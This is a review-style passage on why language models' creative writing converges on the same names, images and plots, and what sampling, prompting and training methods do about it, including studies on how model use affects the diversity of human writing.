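Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, grouped models by release date and compared those from different providers within each group. On Alternate Uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each family, and the trend was downward every time. The direction is therefore convincing for these prompts, but the larger drop, on Alternate Uses, comes from only ten prompts, all with the same format.

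One answer per model also can't show why the distance fell. When researchers measure distance as 1 minus cosine similarity, the average distance between the answers of models A and B is

between = (within A + within B)/2 + ½‖m(A) − m(B)‖²,

where "within" is the average distance between two answers from the same model, and m is the model's average embedding, with each answer's embedding scaled to length 1. If both models start repeating themselves more, the distance between them falls, even if their typical answers are no closer than before. The trend that Patel and colleagues found could therefore come from growing repetition within each model, growing agreement between models, or both.

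*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compares 18 recent models and reports an average embedding distance of 0.101 between answers from the same model and 0.176 between answers from different models. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.075 as the part that reflects differences between the models. The other 0.101 would remain even if both answers came from the same model.

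To compare measures with different scales, the paper uses a normalized score:

N = (random − between) / (random − within),

where "random" is the average distance between answers picked from any model and any prompt. A score of 1 means that two models' answers to a prompt differ no more than two answers from one model. A score of 0 means that they differ as much as random answers do. For embeddings, the calculation is (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101), or 0.905.

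| Measure | Within | Between | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The researchers conclude that models say similar things in different words. The ranking supports this, but the scores can be misleading. Randomly chosen answers usually come from different prompts, so the 0.905 figure has the same weakness as the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*. By raw distance, answers from two different models are 74% further apart than answers from the same model.

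Openings have the opposite problem. How an answer opens depends more on the model than on the prompt. Two random answers nearly always come from different models, so their openings differ about as much as those of two models' answers to the same prompt, which pushes the score toward 0. The paper acknowledges that the random baseline doesn't suit measures like this and uses N only for ranking.

It uses the raw distances to measure changes over time. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance within models changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 and rose on 14. On most measures, then, each model's outputs became more similar to each other, while the outputs of different models became less similar.

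The two studies agree on embedding distance between models, which also fell in this one, by 10%. They disagree about what else changed. Models diverged most in features that matter little to the variety of ideas, such as closing phrases (up 169%), opening phrases (up 85%) and richness of vocabulary (up 78%), but converged in how often they used lists. The 9.6% rise in sentence-matching distance is more relevant, because that measure tracked human judgments of meaning better than embeddings did. The rise suggests that models increasingly cover the same topics but make somewhat different points about them. This study covers only five families of fairly small models, whose sizes and designs also changed from year to year.

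### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

The simplest explanation for why different companies' models produce similar content is that they are trained in similar ways. Wenger, quoted in Duke University's *AI vs Human Creativity*, expected models to be alike because companies train them on the same internet with the same goal. Hamilton and Mimno tested a version of this idea by searching one model's training data for the 11 words that dominate model-written stories.

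The stories came from small versions of four companies' models. The table gives the number of times each word appears per million words.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

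Three of the models each use a different name most often, and Claude rarely uses any of those names. But all of the models write about lighthouses, which appear in 51% of the stories overall, and 56% of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The words are rare in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno looked for them in 2,700 contemporary novels, the web text used to train OLMo 3's base model, and the stories in OLMo 3's public post-training data. The table again gives appearances per million words.

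| | Novels | Fiction on the web | Post-training stories | OLMo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The name "Elara" is about 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in web fiction, and it appears in only three of 272,600 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Much of OLMo's post-training data consists of other assistants' answers, so OLMo may well have learned the name from them. That would explain how a habit spreads from one company's model to another's, but not how the first model acquired it.

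Even in the post-training data, only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories (under 4%) contain any of the 11 words, and some of those may contain only "baker" or "mayor". OLMo uses "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often as the post-training stories do, so the word's frequency in the training data can't alone explain how often the model uses it.

The words are more concentrated in the later stages of training.

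| Stage | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno see this as a sign that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when combined with powerful alignment methods. In the theory of preference tuning, even a mild preference could have such an effect. Suppose the SFT model used one of the words in 3% of its stories, and raters preferred those stories to others 63% of the time. The fitted rewards would then differ by about 0.55. With β = 0.1, tuning to the optimum would multiply the odds of such a story by e^5.5, or about 245, raising the share from 3% to 88%.

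It is unknown whether raters had any such preference. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred answer of each pair, but DPO trains a model on the contrast between the two answers. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the 8.0% would not train the model to favor them. Either counting the words in the rejected answers or giving the prompt "Write a story" to OLMo's SFT and DPO checkpoints would settle this, but the experiment included neither.

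Another possible explanation doesn't involve preferences. Many of the post-training stories respond to detailed requests, often for fan fiction about characters from Japanese media, video games or cartoons. A model asked only to "write a story" may draw mostly on the few examples that answer equally vague requests. If lighthouses are common in those examples, OLMo could be reproducing its data faithfully, and the 3.8% would be the wrong comparison. Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouse stories concentrated among generic fiction, but they did not sort the stories by type of request.

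They suggest that companies train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and that harmless tales about lighthouse keepers remain. They leave this for future work. In their summary, they also say that all current models have probably trained on the preference data containing these words. This is a guess, because they could inspect only OLMo's data.

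### When a favorite name is banned

A larger study of names suggests that which name a model favors matters less than its tendency to favor one. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five objects or ideas, shown as pictograms or given as a list. Without instructions about names, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters on average, and the chance that two characters in a model's stories shared a name was 7.3%.

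The favored names differed by model and language. Ministral 3 favored Elias, Qwen 3.6 favored Elara, and Gemma 3 favored Tiber, though mainly in English. Elias, Elara and Leo were common in all four languages, but the lists of common names otherwise overlapped little. Real-world popularity doesn't fully explain the names. Leo was the top name in both the French stories and the French civil registry, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and 0.7% of births.

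When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, Gemma began repeating Hemlock, and a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid clichés began repeating Fitzwilliam. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that bans shift repetition to other names instead of removing it, but in their data the bans did reduce it. The chance of a shared name fell to about 1.6%. The names also became less natural. The share found in official name records fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

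A method that kept a running count of names did better. The model wrote a story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each. A program chose the most probable set in which every name was rare in that model's earlier stories. This cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4%, while 44% of the English names were still in the records. Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets, which cut repetition by 89% on average even without the count. The models could therefore produce many other names, but rarely did when writing a story in one pass.

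If a model replaces its favorites this easily, removing every Elias from the training data might only lead it to favor another name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say that Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouse stories to their source documents. This overstates the original finding, which was that the documents exist but are too few to explain the pattern.

### Preferences already present in base models

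Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the similarity begins before post-training. They first measured answers from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models after each stage. After SFT, the answers to most prompts already had an average similarity above 0.7, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because Schaeffer and colleagues, using the same embedding model, found about the same similarity between answers with different ideas.

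Their experiments with base models are more informative. They asked three base models to complete metaphors on five topics. With the plain prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the answers varied widely, and Llama 3.1's included a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt to make it read like an assistant's reply. The table gives the most common comparison for each topic and its share of 100 answers.

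| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

None of these models had gone through SFT or preference tuning, yet the answers of all three agree on doubt and language, and those of two agree on time. A few words in an assistant's voice were enough to make their answers less varied. A base model's apparent variety may therefore depend partly on how researchers prompt it, which matters for every comparison between a base model and a finished assistant.

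The researchers also tested whether SFT could create a preference. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1's base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors on other topics. For four of the five topics, the resulting model favored one comparison, although the training data contained none of those comparisons. Adding one example of a topic's most common comparison raised its share to between 48% and 92%. One example of the sixth most common comparison had much less effect, with shares of 1% to 12%. A single food metaphor, such as "time is a sandwich", had no effect.

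Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. The last claim is too strong, because the model did learn the implausible comparison for time after five to seven repetitions. Commercial SFT datasets are far larger and could easily repeat an unusual idea that often.

A base model can also pick up preferences from chatbot output. Recent web text includes a lot of it, and developers may add assistant-style examples before post-training begins. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models to converge. A similar test on base models trained only on text from before chatbots would show which clichés come from human writing and which come from chatbots.

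The explanation also fits some examples better than others. Rivers and thieves are familiar images for time, so a base model could easily learn them from books. The name "Elara" is almost absent from human fiction, so models probably did not learn to prefer it from human writing.

### The effect of preference tuning

Even if models start with similar preferences, preference tuning may make them more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compared matching checkpoints from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 recipes. The average embedding distance between models was 0.252 after SFT. DPO cut it by about a third, to 0.172, and it was 0.164 after RLVR. The models' answers also became more alike in sentence-level content and shared more word sequences, but they became less alike in their use of headers and in how they opened and closed.

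This is the most direct evidence that preference tuning makes different models' content more alike, but it has two limits. DPO also makes each model repeat itself more, which, by the earlier formula, reduces the distance between models even if their typical answers stay equally far apart. Both recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI, so their preference data may have more in common than two rival companies' data would.

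Jiang and colleagues suggest how reward models could contribute to this similarity. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with six reward models' scores. The scores agreed less well with the human ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. If reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, training will favor some of those answers for no good reason, and companies whose reward models share biases will favor the same ones. However, agreement nearly always looks weaker among answers of similar quality, because there is less difference to detect. The experiment also didn't test whether different reward models make the same mistakes, which they would have to do to push different companies' models toward the same answers.

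## Attempts to restore diversity, and what they show about causes

Researchers have tried to make models' output more varied by changing the sampling settings, the prompt or the training, and each attempt also tests a possible cause. If a new prompt brings back a wide range of stories, training can't have erased them. If DPO narrows output less when it uses different preference pairs, the choice of pairs was part of the cause. An attempt is stronger evidence if it varies the plots and not only the words, and if it comes close to the variety of human writers.

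### Temperature and requests for a different story

Thennal D K and Hatzel, who found model plots more alike than human ones, also sampled stories from three Olmo 3 7B checkpoints at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. They measured self-similarity as how often a judge found a model's story closer to a second story by that model for the same prompt than to one by another writer. As the temperature rose, this rate fell from 99.2% to 76.9% for the SFT model but hardly changed for the DPO and reinforcement-learning versions. Top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, had no consistent effect.

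At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities, so the experiment shows how much variety is lost at lower temperatures. The preference-tuned versions had little variety to lose, unlike the SFT model. This fits the theory that preference tuning makes the probabilities too uneven for temperature to have much effect. But even at 1.0, the judge rarely rated the SFT model's stories as closer to a human story than to a model's. The judge was also a small model trained to copy GPT-5's decisions, and its decisions matched people's only 77% of the time.

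In another test, models took turns writing stories for the same prompt. Each saw all the earlier stories, including those by other models in its group, and had to make its own as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to human ones.

Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the stories stayed homogeneous, but their measure could miss an increase in variety. As the earlier formula showed, a model's stories can be closer to one another than to human stories even if they vary as much as human stories do. Asking a model for something different may also move its stories further from what people would write, which would hide a gain in variety.

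### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each. A typical request is for five stories, and the user can also require each to have a probability below 0.10. The method is based on the assumption that a tuned model still gives the most typical response to any prompt. The most typical response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is a single joke, while for "Tell me five jokes about coffee with their probabilities" it is a list of five. Even if the model always gives the same list, picking a joke from it at random cuts the chance of a repeat from 100% to 20%.

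In the main story test, models continued openings from books, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the quality of the continuations. The first two columns of the table average the results for nine models. The last column comes from a separate test, in which people rated how different the plots of DeepSeek-R1's stories were.

| Request | Embedding distance (0–100) | Quality (0–100) | Plot diversity (1–4) |
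|---|---|---|---|
| One story | 22.3 | 59.7 | 2.74 |
| A list of five | 29.6 | 56.9 | 2.76 |
| Five with probabilities | 34.7 | 56.5 | 3.06 |

Over half of the gain in embedding distance came from asking for a list. For DeepSeek-R1, asking for a list raised the distance from 24.8 to 41.8, yet the people who rated its plots saw almost no difference. The two tests used different prompts, but the contrast suggests that much of the extra distance did not come from more varied plots.

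Adding probabilities did raise the plot ratings, by about 0.3 points. This is modest evidence, based on 30 pairs of stories per method, most of them rated by one person. Nobody rated human stories in the same way, so it's unclear how much of the gap with human writers remained.

The plots in the printed examples do vary more with verbalized sampling. When the model was asked for one story beginning "Without a goodbye", all three examples were about a woman named Elara vanishing from her partner's home. With verbalized sampling, a friend moves to Patagonia in one story, the last star goes out in another, and a DJ collapses at the turntables in a third.

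The probabilities may not matter for every task. On questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for every possible answer. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

### Lost, or only hard to reach?

Zhang and colleagues also used verbalized sampling to generate poems from the checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B. When they requested one poem at a time, embedding distance fell from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the distance stayed at about 30 after every stage of post-training.

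A different prompt recovered more variety than DPO had removed, so DPO seems to have made variety harder to elicit without erasing it. The prompt did not recover all the variety lost since the base model, although some of the base model's variety probably came from failed poems. The result covers one family of models and doesn't show whether the same is true of plots.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap with simpler tasks. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. On some tasks, the leading answer was so much more probable than the other that a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

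A model can easily describe a distribution that the prompt states, so a test with 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative. The researchers measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. The error was 0.22 when GPT-4o estimated how the public would answer, and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people and the researchers pooled the answers. GPT-4o's estimates therefore reflected the range of public opinion better than its individual answers did.

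Both SFT and preference tuning seem to widen this gap. On five tasks that required OLMo 2 to follow stated probabilities, the average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Mistral 7B's error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after post-training that its developer describes as SFT without RLHF.

The researchers also added SFT's weight changes to OLMo 2's base model at different strengths. The error rose from 0.236 with none of the changes to 0.317 with all of them and 0.410 at 125% strength. This is good evidence that SFT itself causes part of the problem.

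The chat format may be another cause. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that the markers separating a user's turn from the assistant's made story completions more alike, even at high temperatures. Some of the loss of diversity may therefore depend on cues that prompt the model to act as an assistant.

### Changing what preference tuning rewards

Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps DPO's training objective but chooses the pairs differently. DivPO generates many answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and groups those near the top of the range of scores and those near the bottom. It then uses the most unusual answer in the high-scoring group as the preferred answer and the most common one in the low-scoring group as the rejected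 answer.

Suppose a model writes three lighthouse stories that score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, a smuggling story that scores 0.85 and a heist story that scores 0.35. DPO would train the model to prefer the best lighthouse story to the heist, making lighthouse stories more likely. If DivPO treats scores within 0.15 of the highest as good and those within 0.15 of the lowest as bad, and the lighthouse stories are the model's most probable outputs, it would train the model to prefer the smuggling story to the worst lighthouse story. This steers the model away from the stock plot while still favoring the higher-scoring story.

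Lanchantin and colleagues first tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. DivPO produced up to 45.6% more variety than DPO and up to 30% more than the original model. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, and DPO's training pairs only contrasted correctly formatted answers with badly formatted ones. DPO still reduced variety, so raters' tastes, including typicality bias, can't explain that loss. The loss resembles the drift that GX-Chen and colleagues saw when they rewarded two numbers equally.

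The paper also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity, with its method's answers winning about as often as those from standard methods. But in one of its story tasks, the model only has to give five keywords to go with a title. This makes variety easy to measure, though unusual keywords don't guarantee an unusual plot.

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective instead. The method calculates how far each answer deviates from the others for the same prompt and gives more weight to good but unusual answers. The Decoder reports a 23% gain in diversity and a 5% drop in a quality score based on Reddit data. For a prompt about a frightened new king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while the modified Llama 3.1 8B wrote about bear princes and an underwater haunting.

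A later comparison found a much larger trade-off. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the DPO version of this method (DDPO) and with their own method, DivLM. They also tested DQO, which Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, 2026) designed to reward quality and variety of meaning together. People rated quality and diversity from 1 to 5.

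| | Embedding distance | Rated quality | Rated diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.125 | – | – |
| DQO | 0.135 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 4.02 | 3.87 |
| Human stories | 0.297 | – | – |

Only 1.7% of the DDPO stories were complete, according to the researchers' automatic check. That may be due to how they trained the model, since Chung and colleagues saw nothing so severe. The DDPO results also show why embedding distance is a poor target on its own. DDPO had the highest distance of the trained models, but people rated its stories as much less diverse than DivLM's, perhaps partly because their quality was so low.

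DivLM first trains the base model on 18 million tokens of books. It then adds back 60% of the difference in weights between the original assistant and its base model, which restores the ability to follow instructions. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning on groups of ten stories, rewarding quality and an even spread of genres, tones and styles, and penalizing names shared between stories.

DivLM's stories reached 76% of the human embedding distance, up from 42% for the original model. DDPO's reached 79%, but very few were complete. Both the books and the reinforcement learning contributed. Reinforcement learning alone gave a distance of 0.167, while the books alone gave 0.174 but left most stories unfinished. Adding back more of the assistant's weights made stories more reliable and less varied, much as more SFT did in the experiment by Jang and colleagues.

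But DivLM doesn't reward differences in plot. A romance and a space adventure could both follow the pattern of trouble, trial and success. A 2026 workshop paper, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, tested for this kind of sameness by looking at stories' emotional arcs and types of opening. Emotional arcs are closer to plot than names or keywords are, though they don't fully describe a story's events. Both arcs and openings still became less varied when models had gone through training meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies implicit preferences for certain patterns.

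### Fine-tuning on human writing

SFT can also make a model's output more varied, depending on the data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the narrowing during SFT to fine-tuning data that are less varied than the pretraining text, and finds that larger models narrow more. If the data are the cause, more varied examples should reduce the narrowing.

The survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues support this. Fine-tuning on people's answers brought the ratio of the models' matches to human matches close to 1. A ratio below 1 would mean that a model varies too much.

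The same test on programming problems measured the similarity of the programs' structure instead of exact matches. Before fine-tuning, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some wrote less varied programs than people did and others wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratios toward 1, the human level, whether they started above or below it. SFT therefore does not necessarily produce low variety.

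However, a ratio of 1 doesn't mean the model has learned the human pattern. Suppose 90% of human stories end happily and 10% sadly, so that the endings of two randomly chosen stories match 82% of the time. If a model wrote equal numbers of each, its endings would match 50% of the time, for a ratio of 0.61. A model that wrote 90% sad endings would have a ratio of exactly 1, even though it had reversed the human preference.

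Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model's chance of a match can't differ from the human one by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. This guarantee is useful for short answers but not for whole stories, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token story has a divergence of 5, which gives a limit of about 2.2, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

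Fine-tuning on books can change a model's prose substantially. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 trained writers and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The same writers later judged pairs of passages without knowing which were human. When the models had only a prompt with examples, the writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned models on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage in 62% of comparisons.

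These models can therefore write in styles other than the familiar chatbot one. But the experiment measured quality and fidelity to an author's style, not variety, and the prompts largely determined what each passage was about. Models fine-tuned this way could differ from one another in style even if each still produced the same story every time.

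## What happens to people's writing when they use models

A model that repeats itself makes people's writing more alike only to the extent that they use what it gives them. Suppose two writers each need a name for a hero, and each takes the model's suggestion with probability a. Let M be the chance that two of the model's suggestions match, and H the chance of a match when at least one writer thinks of a name alone. The chance that the two heroes share a name is then

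a²M + (1 − a²)H.

In the earlier example of stories sent to a magazine, M was 33% and H was 1%. If both writers always use the model's name, their heroes share a name 33% of the time. If each writer uses the model's name a third of the time, their heroes share a name 4.6% of the time. Selective use therefore removes much of the repetition, if seeing the model's suggestions doesn't change what people write for themselves.

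### Essays written with a base model and a tuned one

The experiment most directly relevant to preference tuning is in Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). They hired 38 freelancers experienced in writing or copyediting to write short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as whether colleges should pay athletes. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 (davinci), and one with text-davinci-003, a version of InstructGPT that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. This gave 100 essays per condition.

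When a writer pressed Tab, the software offered five short continuations of the essay. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject or edit all of them. To compare content, the researchers had GPT-3.5 summarize each essay as a list of key points.

| | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text from the model | – | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity of key points (shared word sequences) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
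| Similarity of whole essays (embeddings) | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| Key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |

The essays written with the tuned model were significantly more alike than those from either other group. The base model made no significant difference, although writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each model.

Keystroke records show that the extra similarity came from the tuned model's contributions, which were more repetitive. Its five suggestions overlapped with one another nearly twice as much as the base model's did (0.20 against 0.11). The text that people typed themselves was about as varied with either model as without one. In the formula, M was higher for the tuned model and H hardly changed. Some of the repetition came from the model restating the question. The phrase "selfish to pursue risky sports", for example, appeared 11 times in essays on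 a topic with almost the same wording.

The base-model condition helps separate the effect of preference tuning from the effect of having any suggestions at all, which a comparison between AI help and no help can't do. Both models offered suggestions in the same way and contributed similar amounts of text, so the cause must be some difference between the models.

Preference tuning is only one such difference. The tuned model had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which removed most of the variety in some of the checkpoint comparisons, and no writers used a version with only supervised fine-tuning. The tuned model, text-davinci-003, also wasn't a tuned version of davinci, the model it was compared with. OpenAI's documentation described it as an improvement on text-davinci-002, whose base was a later model than davinci. Both models in the experiment are long out of date, and the participants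 wrote opinion essays, not stories.

The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they treated essays as independent, even though the similarity between two essays counts toward both of their scores and some writers contributed three essays to each condition. Essays written with the tuned model had the highest median similarity of key points on seven of the ten topics.

### Stories that start from a model's idea

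The main experiment on fiction is Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone. The second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the third up to five. About 88% of those with the option requested at least one idea.

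Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. "Usefulness" in the table combines how well a story suited its audience with how likely it seemed to become a published book. All figures are changes relative to the group that worked alone.

| | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

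The stories were better on average but more alike. The increase in similarity is small on a 100-point scale, but it is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range spanned by the stories that people wrote alone.

Writers couldn't copy and paste GPT-4's text, so the similarity probably came more from its ideas than its wording. Doshi and Hauser also found that stories by writers with access to ideas were about four points closer to a GPT-4 idea than stories by people who worked alone. They compared each story with the idea its writer had received or, if the writer had received none, with a random idea on the same topic. A story will usually be closer to the idea it started from than to another idea on the same topic, so this result shows that writers followed their suggestions, but not that the suggestions were alike.

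The benefits went mostly to people who had scored low on the Divergent Association Task, which asks people to name ten unrelated words. When these writers could get up to five ideas from the model, ratings of their stories rose by as much as 10.7% for novelty and 26.6% for how well written they were. The highest scorers on the test gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use the model but the range of stories shrinks if everyone does.

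That outcome depends partly on how people use the model. Every idea in the experiment came from the same basic request for a story summary on the topic. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with 300 plots that a model wrote using ten different personas. Stories based on these plots were as diverse as those people wrote without help, and some evidence suggested they were more diverse when writers saw only one plot. A writer who types a short request into a chatbot doesn't get this variety unless the developer has built it in.

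Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, reversed the roles by having a person contribute one step to a story otherwise written by AI. Each story passed through a chain of planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision, with a different contributor at each stage. 333 people took part. Raters found stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains, but the all-AI stories were less diverse.

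Adding one person increased diversity most when that person planned the story or revised it at the end. The gain from a human plan survived the AI stages that followed and did not come with lower creativity, whereas human revision made the stories less creative. A person who wrote the draft from an AI plan, or only reviewed the draft, added much less diversity. The AI agents tended to keep and expand existing material, while people more often cut or transformed it, which may explain why the source of the plan mattered. Each condition had fewer than 30 chains, so the ranking of the roles is less certain than the overall pattern.

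### The average effect

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant homogenizing effect. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect size of d = 0.334, meaning that works' average similarity to the rest of their group was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If the similarity scores follow a normal distribution, a random AI-assisted work would score higher than a random unassisted work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The estimate held up in sensitivity analyses, and publication bias did not explain it.

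This effect is much weaker than the repetition in unedited model stories. The opening formula suggests one reason: people use only part of what a model produces. But the 19 studies also include visual art and idea generation and measure similarity in different ways, so their average is not an estimate of the effect on fiction.

The homogenizing effect was larger when people looked for ideas within constraints, such as ways to improve public transportation, than when they did very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the analysis found no strong evidence of differences among open exercises, writing and visual art. De Rooij and Biskjaer suggested to Dolan that model output limits the ideas people have afterwards, as examples did in older psychology experiments.

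A few of the studies also tested people on new tasks after they had stopped using AI, and their work still seemed more alike. If this is right, using a model also raises H, the chance that ideas people come up with on their own will match. Padmakumar and He saw no sign of this within a single essay, but repeated use over months could have a different effect. The evidence that the effect persists is preliminary because it comes from so few studies.

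### When a model rewrites a finished text

Many people write a draft themselves and ask a model to improve it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) studied this as part of an analysis of more than 880,000 texts. It found that rewriting by language models cut the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

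The complexity score averages five features, including the richness of a text's vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. Low variance means that different people's texts are about equally complex. The researchers had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. The table gives the change in variance for two of the instructions, to rephrase the text and to use the best syntax and grammar.

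| Model and instruction | Reddit stories | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −16% | −21% |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −24% | −18% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −31% | −22% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −25% | −21% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −50% | −29% |
| Llama 3 70B, grammar | −24% | +23% |

Most of the changes are reductions, but some fall outside the 21% to 50% range. The drop for Gemini's rephrased stories was not statistically significant, and Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied when asked to fix their grammar.

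The experiment compares the rewritten texts with their originals, so it provides good evidence that rewriting makes style more uniform. It provides little evidence about plot, because the models were reworking stories that people had already invented. Across all the datasets, 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to their originals. The models also rewrote every text in full, and no author could reject changes, so the effect should be smaller for writers who accept only some edits.

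Rewriting also shifted texts in particular directions. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from their original writing, then applied them to the rewritten versions, where the average F1 score fell by about 6 percentage points. The classifiers also became more likely to label authors as older and to label members of the US Congress, including Republicans, as Democrats. The drop in F1 doesn't prove that rewriting removed the information about authors, because classifiers trained on the originals would probably do worse on any altered text. New classifiers trained on rewritten texts might recover some of that information.

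### Trends since ChatGPT

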